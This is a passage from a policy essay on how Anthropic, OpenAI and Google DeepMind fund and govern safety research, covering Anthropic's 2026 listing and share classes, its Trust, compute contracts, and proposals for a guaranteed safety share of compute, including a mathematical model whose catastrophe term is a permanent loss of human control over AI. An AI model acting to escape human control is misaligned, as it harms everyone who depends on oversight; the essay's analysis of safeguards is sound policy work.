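These conditions are stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law, which only requires directors to balance the two. But they protect a safety budget only if allocating chips counts as a safety decision. An executive who halved a safety team's quarterly chip allocation would probably call it an ordinary operating decision.

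The Foundation's stake also gives it a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow. If holding back a model cut the company's value by 5%, a 26% stake worth $130 billion would lose $6.5 billion on paper, money the Foundation could otherwise spend on its charitable work. Most of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board. They may well put safety first despite this incentive, but the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors have no such stake.

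OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. In June 2026, it said it had recently filed a confidential draft prospectus and that a listing "may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls* reported that by November, OpenAI expected to list in 2027. Regulators can review a confidential draft before the public sees it. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, its executives have a reason to make the company attractive to future shareholders but don't have to show them audited accounts.

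### Anthropic's suppliers as investors

Before its listing, Anthropic raised money in private rounds, much of it from companies that sell or rent it chips. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. That purchase was at least twice the two companies' combined investment.

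Amazon and Google are both suppliers to Anthropic and shareholders in it. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, they are among the business partners who hold shares without votes. Such investors can still influence the lab if it expects to need more money from them. AllMind cites an Amazon filing from July 2026 showing $15 billion left on a funding facility that expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the listing counts as one, the facility will remain open until May 2029.

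A chip supplier earns the same whether Anthropic uses its chips to run safety tests or to train new products, so it has no direct reason to oppose safety experiments. But its future orders depend on Anthropic's sales. A supplier that has also invested in Anthropic has two reasons to want growth, and may be impatient with a delay that postpones its next order, even if Anthropic still pays in full for its current chips.

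### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and the shares closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to investors including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, as Asianet Newsable reported.

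The new shareholders got very little control. Anthropic's prospectus lists five classes of shares. In the table, "economic rights" means the right to a share of the company's value, including any dividends.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, but no more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven cofounders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
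| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the cofounders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on shareholder proposals and on the election of every director the Trust doesn't choose. Each founder who remains in the jointly owned company has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. With all seven present, four can decide. Issuing more shares to the public doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1%.

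Anthropic's founders together own about a tenth of the company through their ordinary shares, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, they could own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes. This is a strong protection against investor pressure to change safety spending, whether investors want to cut it or raise it.

If the founders can't agree by majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Suppose one founder leaves and the other six split three to three over a shareholder proposal. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, 60% of the Class F votes will be too, and the proposal will pass. Public shareholders would then decide a question that divides the founders, which might well be one about safety.

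Lichtenberg reports that the founders' control ends, and their Class F share disappears, once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the jointly owned company for 90 days. Until then, the 50.1% does not shrink as founders leave. If only three remained, any two of them could control it.

After the sunset, shareholders would elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Shareholders couldn't replace all of those directors at once, because Anthropic would divide the board into three groups serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

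### What the Trust can do, and how others can overrule it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, and its power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a design in which the Trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. The Trust's share has no expiry date, unlike the founders' share.

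The Trust can't order Anthropic to give a safety team more chips. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The Trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the Trust thought Amodei was giving the safety teams too few resources, it would first have to persuade the directors it elects to act. If they refused, it could replace them with people who would. This is a serious power, but using it would be a slow and drastic way to settle a dispute over one quarter's chips.

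The Trust's majority can also be weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the board had seven seats in early October 2026. The Trust could fill four of them but had left one vacant since a director resigned in May. The other three belonged to Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and a director elected by investors. If the six directors split three to three, the chief executive could break the tie. The Trust was partly responsible for its weaker position, because it could have regained its majority by filling the empty seat.

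The trustees also need to understand what they are overseeing. The four in office at the October filing were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds may be very good at recognising a misleading management report, but they would probably need outside help to judge whether 6% of research compute is enough for safety.

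Other shareholders can overrule the Trust under some conditions. The 2023 design let a large enough majority of them change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power. loops found no such provision in Anthropic's charter as of October 2026. The charter allowed the Trust's share to be converted into ordinary shares only if the Trust agreed. loops therefore presumed that the override was in the Trust's own agreement, which Anthropic hadn't yet published. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

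Whether that is a serious weakness depends on the employees. Many people joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and they might refuse to help the founders weaken the Trust to cut safety work. At OpenAI in 2023, though, employees sided overwhelmingly with the chief executive against the directors. The trustees would have to expect a similar reaction if they removed directors over a budget dispute that few employees knew about. Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires, and some of them would also consider how a public fight would affect the share price.

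### What Anthropic told investors about safety

The reported breakdown of Anthropic's costs has no separate line for safety, although the company could have published a safety budget in the prospectus. Investors learned how much Anthropic expects to pay particular cloud companies over several years, but not how much it spends on alignment research each quarter.

Anthropic told investors that safety could cost them money. According to NDTV Profit, the company warned that pursuing its public benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even where this hurt near-term shareholder value. A draft filing seen by Reuters went beyond the near term, warning of decisions that could conflict with investors' "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

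This warning covers decisions like the six-week delay to pretraining, announced 11 days after the listing. Such a disclosure makes it harder for shareholders to claim that Anthropic hid the possibility of delays, and executives who want to slow down can cite it when investors object. But it doesn't commit Anthropic to delaying anything, or to funding safety work during a delay.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was downplaying both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He read the prospectus to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The November delay went further, because Anthropic acted without waiting for an agreement.

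Amodei was much less guarded on the day of the listing. He promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He also said that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, and that its staff would have to put more of their effort into checking that its systems were safe. The staff transfers announced later that month fit this promise. Still, neither the warnings in the prospectus nor his statement specifies how much money or compute a safety team could ask for.

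### Google DeepMind and its parent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. DeepMind lost money for years while it did research with little immediate commercial use. Its parent company covered the losses, and in 2019 wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. A lab with a rich parent can afford long-term research because it doesn't have to convince new investors every year, but the parent decides how much money it gets.

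The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had negotiated with Google for years over greater independence. One idea was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, on the argument that a single company shouldn't control powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing. The outcome isn't surprising, since the founders wanted Google to keep paying for a lab it would control less, and they had no comparable source of money.

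DeepMind became more closely tied to Google in 2023, when Google combined it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The merged lab develops Gemini, which Google uses across its products. The lab's safety researchers now work for a company that has to divide its chips among training Gemini, running its own services and serving outside customers.

Anthropic, one of those customers, expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind may therefore compete for chips with a rival lab that pays for them.

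Google DeepMind's case shows that a stock listing doesn't by itself make a lab's safety budget public, especially when the lab is one part of a very large company. Alphabet, the listed company that owns Google, publishes quarterly results, but it reports the cost of developing general AI models together with other shared expenses and doesn't publish a budget for DeepMind's safety teams. The best outside figure for those teams is still the narrow count of 30 full-time equivalents in technical safety research, and there is no public figure for safety's share of DeepMind's compute to compare with Anthropic's 6%.

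The table compares the arrangements, with separate rows for Anthropic before and after its listing.

| Lab | Who controls the money | What the next payment depends on | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Executives, under a board appointed by the Foundation | Private investors, who may set conditions | No full public accounts before a listing |
| Anthropic before November 2026 | Executives, under a board elected by the Trust, common shareholders and investors | Sales and a few large investors, several of them suppliers | Occasional announcements, then the October prospectus |
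| Anthropic since November 2026 | Executives, under a board elected by the Trust and, for now, the founders | Sales and, if it needs more money, the share price or lenders | Audited accounts and quarterly results, without a separate safety budget |
| Google DeepMind | Google's executives | Google's own budget | Alphabet's accounts, which combine its costs with others |

### How compute contracts raise the price of safety work

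Anthropic has promised to buy far more compute than it uses today. In November, it reported total contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, plus $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Mowshowitz put the compute commitments at about $800 billion in October. Kahawatungu counted $637 billion in contracts with named suppliers. The totals cover different sets of contracts, so they don't necessarily conflict.

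Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would need more than 13 years of revenue to cover its $895.4 billion in commitments. The payments are spread over years in which Anthropic expects to be much larger, and Mowshowitz estimated that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. But the commitments make sense only if sales keep growing quickly, so a decision that slows sales has become more expensive.

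Under one contract, Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's average monthly spending on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If Anthropic reserved 5% of the contract's capacity for safety research, about $155 million of the monthly payment would go to that research.

The real cost to Anthropic could be higher or much lower. If customers are waiting for capacity, the company gives up the revenue those chips could have earned. At the 40% gross margin in Epoch AI's figures for 2025, chips that cost $155 million would bring in about $258 million. If the chips would otherwise sit idle and Anthropic has to pay for them anyway, letting a safety team use them costs almost nothing extra.

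Safety teams may therefore find it easiest to get compute just after a large batch of chips arrives, before customers and training runs are using all of them. But they could lose those chips as easily as chips borrowed during a training pause.

Fixed contracts can also put pressure on the rest of a budget. For example, a lab might expect revenue of $100 billion, owe $70 billion to compute suppliers and spend $20 billion on everything else, leaving a planned profit of $10 billion. If revenue comes in 10% below plan, the profit disappears. The lab can't quickly reduce the $70 billion, so executives who want to restore the profit have to cut the other $20 billion, which includes the safety staff's pay.

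The effect of a fall in revenue on the safety team's compute depends on why revenue fell. When customers leave, the lab has spare chips, and safety researchers could end up with more chips but fewer people to use them. But if customers are leaving for a rival's better model, executives may want all the spare chips to train a competing model, and could cut the safety team's staff and compute in the same quarter.

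### Whether a listing helps or hurts

Critics of a listing worry mainly about quarterly results. At July's rate of roughly $30 million a week, Anthropic's safety work would use about $390 million of compute in a quarter. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, which implies a profit of about $1.85 billion. Renting chips to double safety compute would have cost only 2.3% of revenue but cut that profit by about a fifth. Investors would notice that drop, and without a separate figure for safety spending, they might mistake it for poor cost control.

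Disappointed investors can't vote the founders out, and Anthropic has raised enough money that it probably doesn't need to raise more soon. But the founders' personal wealth still depends on the share price. Each owns about 243 million ordinary shares, worth about $23.6 billion at the first day's close. A 10% fall would cost each founder about $2.4 billion on paper, including about $470 million from the fifth they don't plan to give away. Because they have pledged most of their fortunes, they may care less about such a loss, but they also know it would leave less for their chosen charities.

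The share price also affects hiring and retention. Companies like Anthropic pay staff partly in shares, so a falling price makes rivals' job offers more attractive. Even executives who never speak to fund managers would hear about the price from engineers they are trying to keep.

Founder control doesn't always favour safety, either. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of its votes, so outside shareholders couldn't force the company to give more attention to children's safety. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted shareholder activists who tried for years to raise the issue at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Anthropic's founders have shown much more concern about the risks of AI, but its public shareholders will have just as little power if that changes.

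Anthropic's share price after it announced the November delay is weak evidence of how investors feel about safety, because index funds were buying the shares on the same day. These funds buy shares to match a stock market index, whatever the news is. If the delay had lowered the price by 3% and the funds' buying had raised it by 3%, the price wouldn't have moved, and an observer might wrongly conclude that investors didn't mind the delay. The reaction to a later delay, announced on an ordinary trading day, would be more informative.

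The best argument for a stock listing is that it makes false statements riskier for the company. Under US securities law, buyers can sue over a material false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they generally have to show intent or recklessness. Rules against fraud also cover private share sales, but a private lab has fewer investors and makes fewer formal statements for them to check.

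Suppose a listed lab claims that 6% of its research compute goes to safety when the true figure is 3%. A safety researcher who knows this can tell the lab's lawyers that it has misled the market, and they will take that more seriously than a complaint about a broken promise to the team. If OpenAI had been listed when it made the 20% promise, and the promise had included a clear definition and schedule, Superalignment's leaders would have had a similar argument.

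The protection has two large gaps. Shareholders can recover money only if the false statement affected the share price, and investors may not care about a shortfall in safety spending until there is an accident. Specific false claims are also easier to punish than vague ones. A careful lawyer would advise executives to leave out the 6% figure and say instead that they take safety seriously, which is almost impossible to disprove.

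A listing also makes it easier to enforce Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors who fail to balance profit against the public purpose. At a private company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's first closing price would be worth about $35 billion. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so a small group of wealthy critics could bring a case. They would probably lose a suit over how many chips one team gets, because courts give directors wide discretion. They might have a better chance if they could show the board had never asked how much the company was spending on safety.

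Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company is due by the end of March 2027. If Anthropic disclosed there what share of its 2026 research compute went to safety, investors and safety staff would have a full-year figure that the company could be sued for getting wrong.

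## Proposals for a guaranteed share of computing power

A lab that publishes the share of its compute going to safety can still cut that share the next quarter. A guaranteed minimum would prevent cuts below a set level. Researchers have proposed several versions since OpenAI made its loosely worded 20% promise in July 2023.

### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Many kinds of research would count, including making AI systems honest and easier to supervise, understanding their inner workings, reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities, and building defences against people who misuse AI.

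The call is for a share of funding rather than computing power, so a company could meet it by hiring many researchers and giving them hardly any compute. It sets no deadline and provides no way to check the figure. It also describes a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is true only if capability research also gets about a third and the rest goes to something else.

Anthropic estimated that safety received 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026. It would have to give safety more than five times that share to reach a third.

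### Minimum shares for customers and for safety

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, made a more detailed proposal in August 2026. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government require leading AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research, leaving no more than 5% for capability research. The percentages are examples. The main purpose is to slow AI development, and safety research is one use for the chips that a slowdown frees.

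A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the proposal would instead require a company to publish the code and results of everything it ran on its safety chips, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. If the company used those chips for capability research, it would bear the whole cost and its competitors would get the results for free. Auditors would mostly have to check that the company had published the work.

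Publication could make the research less useful, because a company might keep its best code out of any experiment it had to publish. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability research. It would raise the minimum to 25% once the rules seemed to produce more safety research than capability research. It also takes seriously a private version, in which auditors would judge whether the work is safety research and estimate how much it helps the company's own models.

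A company could also evade the customer minimum by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and counting the work as customer use. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

In August, the group thought a well-run limit on each company's risk would be better than fixed shares. Fixed shares add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, whereas the group thinks a slowdown is worth most near the end. But shares are easier to verify, and a government can't easily use them to punish one company. By December, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) favoured caps on research and development compute over Amodei's plan to block models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards.

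Lifland's figures help explain this preference. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the real delay would be slightly longer. Still, a cap alone does not guarantee a safety team any computing power, because a lab could use all the freed chips to serve customers.

### How Gan's model works

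Raising the safety minimum means taking compute from either capability research or customers. The economist Gan compares these two options with a mathematical model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can do all of a lab's programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, during which the lab's compute doubles every six months. The lab divides its compute among capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*):

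*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The speed at which models improve depends on the lab's total compute, *K*, and on how much the current model helps with research, *φ*:

speed of progress = *φ* × √(*x* × *K*)

Speed scales with the square root of the research share, so halving the share cuts the speed to about 71% of what it was. A lab that halved the share from the start would finish in 22.1 months instead of 18.

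Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*:

monthly growth of *S* = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%))

Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so raising the safety share of compute from 5% to 10% increases total learning by only about a fifth.

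The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The risk of it in any month is

monthly risk = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of running models at the current level for a month, and *k* is the danger of each step up in capability. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves all later risk. The monthly risks over the takeoff add up to *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

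A regulator chooses the shares that minimize *H*, within two limits. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab.

### Who should give up the compute

A lab that takes compute for safety from serving customers still develops new capabilities on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays better models, which allows more time to build up safety knowledge but also means the lab spends longer at each dangerous level of capability.

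Customers lose something in both cases. When research slows, they wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff ends. Capability research is the better source when

risk removed ÷ services lost, if research pays > risk removed ÷ services lost, if customers pay

The table applies this test to one extra percentage point of compute for safety, after customers have already given up enough to raise the safety share to 14.8%. It restates Gan's results with services as a percentage of what customers would have received during the takeoff.

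| Who gives up the compute | Cut in *H* | Services lost | Cut in *H* per 1% of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the chips it frees at the end | 0.041 | 2.11% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 0.041 | 1.18% | 0.035 |

Taking the compute from capability research always removes more risk here than taking it from customers, but it can also harm customers much more. The compute should come from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute after the takeoff, and from capability research if they could use less.

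The break-even point rises if the regulator lets customers lose more. Once customers' share has fallen to about 22%, each further cut hurts them so much that capability research becomes the better source of chips, even if every chip freed by cutting customers' share is usable.

### From 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%

At full speed, the probability of catastrophe in the main case is 75%. A constant safety share of 14.8%, taken entirely from customers, cuts it to 57.7%. A schedule that gives safety more compute early on, with the same loss to customers, cuts it to 51%. This schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and lowers the share in steps to 5% by the middle of the capability range. If the full-speed probability is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%. In both cases *H* falls by about half.

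Letting the regulator cut capability research as well improves the 51% by less than one percentage point. Almost all of the benefit in the main case therefore comes from the size and timing of the customers' contribution.

Early safety work does well in the model because it reduces all later risk. Customers also lose least at the start, when AI systems are weakest and the lab has fewer chips. Both points count against reading OpenAI's 2023 promise as allowing it to provide most of the computing power late.

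Gan's proposal also conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to start at 5% and rise to 25%. Part of the disagreement is about enforcement. Gan assumes that the regulator can already see what each chip is doing, while the AI Futures Project starts low because no one has yet tested the rules.

The argument for spending early also depends on how much AI will help with safety research. In Gan's main case, capability research becomes ten times as productive by the end of the takeoff, while the productivity of safety research stays flat. The argument can fail only if safety research becomes more than about 3.2 times as productive over the same period. A tenfold gain in safety research doesn't seem far-fetched, and it could make it better to use safety compute late.

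Gan's main schedule also cuts capability research much less than the AI Futures Project's shares do, leaving it with 50% of compute. By Gan's formula, a lab that cut capability research to 5% from the start would finish about 15 months late, exceeding the 12-month limit. But the AI Futures Project expects published safety research to advance capability about as much as another 5% of compute would. If so, the delay would be about ten months.

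### Committing to a share in advance

A regulator would have to set a minimum before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tests 13 possibilities, including some where safety research is only a quarter or half as productive as in the main case, and others where knowledge gained from weak models helps less with strong ones. The regulator picks one constant set of shares for all 13, and Gan compares the result with the best constant shares for each.

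In the ten cases where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the fixed choice is never more than 0.28 percentage points worse, and the shares that work best in one case also work well in the others. The regulator knows in advance how much customers will lose under each set of shares, because that loss doesn't depend on how well the safety research goes.

This finding compares constant shares only with other constant shares, so it is narrower than it may seem. In the main case, a constant share funded by customers is 6.7 points worse than the best time-varying schedule Gan found. Keeping the share constant therefore worsens the result far more than not knowing how productive the research will be.

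The exception is safety work that also advances capability. In these cases, a chip used for safety adds a fifth as much to capability as a research chip does, and the fixed choice can be 5.9 points worse than an informed one. Better models arrive sooner than planned, so customers lose less than the regulator expected, and an informed regulator would have required more safety compute. These cases could easily be the norm, since much alignment work also improves the product.

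### Which results depend on assumed values

The comparison between the two sources follows from the equations, but nearly all the percentages depend on chosen inputs. The 75% and the 18 months come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If the pause cut it only to 50%, the best customer-funded schedule would end with a 58% probability of catastrophe instead of 51%. If the pause cut it to 30%, the schedule would end at 43%.

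The main case also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. In a version where the danger continues at full strength afterward, the fixed choice leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

Realistic changes in the assumed values can change where the extra safety compute should come from. If capability research uses more than 64% of a lab's compute, rather than 50%, the extra should come from capability research, regardless of how much compute customers can use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the safety work itself, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

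Gan models a single lab whose rivals don't respond. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code. The results deserve an independent check before a regulator relies on them.

### A fixed share in practice

A lab can meet a minimum safety share by relabeling existing work, without reassigning any chips. For example, a hypothetical lab might use 6,000 of its 100,000 chips for safety when a new law requires 15,000. If another 9,000 chips are already training models to follow instructions, the lab can call that work alignment and comply immediately.

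Monitoring offers a similar opportunity, since counting it as safety would raise the share even if safety researchers got no more chips.

A published definition can settle whether monitoring counts as safety work, but not how to classify every mixed project. The AI Futures Project's publication rule reduces what a company gains by relabelling other research as safety work. The rule works least well for research that helps only one company, such as tuning the settings for its own model, because publishing it would help rivals little. Some real safety results, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, are too dangerous to publish, so an auditor would have to approve exceptions for them.

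Auditors wouldn't need to check every job. Suppose a tenth of the compute that a lab labels as safety is really product work. If an auditor draws 50 jobs at random, weighted by compute, the chance of finding at least one false label is over 99%. Getting the lab to agree that the label is false would be harder.

Labs may also lack the records an audit would need. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels. A lab has to label jobs as they run before an auditor can sample them.

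A lab could also comply on paper by reserving 15,000 chips for safety and leaving half of them unused, or by handing over its oldest ones. A minimum should therefore count the chip-hours that safety researchers use, adjusted for each chip's computing power. This would tempt labs to run pointless experiments at the end of a quarter to reach the minimum. They would have less reason to do so if they could make up a small shortfall in the next quarter.

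A large minimum might also provide more compute than the researchers can use well. In the third quarter of 2026, 25% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending would have been about $2.5 billion, more than six times its July rate of spending on safety. Divided among the 119 safety staff counted by Glass.ai and the 124 or more people who moved in the autumn, that would have been about $10 million each for the quarter. AI agents can use a lot of chips, but people still have to check their results. In Gan's formula, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% increases learning by only 62%.

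The AI Futures Project's proposal sensibly addresses this problem by starting slowly and by letting companies donate safety compute to nonprofits, which may have good experiments planned but no chips to run them on.

A strict minimum could also hamper a lab's response to an emergency, such as a cyberattack that takes thousands of chips to investigate. A minimum set as a quarterly average would let the lab divert those chips and make up the difference in other weeks. If the minimum is 10% and the lab gives safety research no compute for two of the 13 weeks, it has to average 11.8% in the other 11. However, a long experiment might be ruined by two weeks without compute, so a quarterly minimum also needs a lower weekly one.

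The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, prefers a conditional rule, which would give companies a reason to move compute and staff to safety or to customers only once automated AI research passed a set level of risk. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any measure to cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the severe risks never appear. A permanent 25% minimum probably fails that test, while 5% might pass. But if a lab waits for the threshold, its safety team may suddenly receive thousands of chips before it has the people or plans to use them. The team would also have missed the early months, when safety compute is most valuable in Gan's model.

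### A pledge that outsiders could check

The draft pledge below is for a single lab. Its numbers are examples, and a lab could change them without weakening the way the pledge works.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Base | All chip-hours the lab uses, on chips it owns or rents, including those serving customers. A published table converts every type of chip to one standard. |
| Period | Every calendar quarter from January 2027 to December 2030. |
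| Minimum | 8% of the base over each quarter, and at least 4% in each week. |
| Safety work | Experiments whose main purpose is to find, explain or reduce dangerous behaviour or misuse of AI models. Routine monitoring, ordinary computer security and training runs for models the lab sells do not count. The lab publishes code and results within six months unless the auditor approves an exception. |
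| What counts | Chip-hours that these experiments used, including experiments by outside nonprofits on donated compute. Reserved but idle chips do not count. |
| Auditor | A firm with no other business with the lab, chosen by independent directors. It sees all job records, draws its own sample and publishes the share within 45 days of the quarter's end, without needing the lab's approval. |
| Emergencies and shortfalls | The lab may suspend the weekly minimum for up to 14 days a quarter if it tells the auditor the same day. It adds any missing chip-hours to the next quarter's minimum. |
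| Changes | The lab gives a year's public notice before it weakens or ends the pledge. |

The pledge is a share of the lab's total compute because a lab could shrink a narrower base. If the pledge covered only research and development, the lab could reclassify some research as service to free users. If two-thirds of the lab's compute goes to research and development, 8% of the total equals 12% of research and development compute, or twice Anthropic's July estimate.

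Excluding monitoring is the most debatable choice, because monitoring may prevent more harm next month than any experiment. But research compute needs the protection more, and the lab could report its monitoring separately.

Embedded evaluators could do the auditor's job if they met the independence rule and the labs also assigned them to check compute records. Amodei's plan would already give them offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

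Suppose the lab uses 100 million chip-hours in the first quarter of 2027. The pledge then requires 8 million for safety. The lab reserves 9 million, researchers use 7.5 million, and the auditor rejects half a million of those as product work. By mid-May, the auditor publishes a share of 7%, and the lab owes its safety researchers another million chip-hours on top of the next quarter's minimum.
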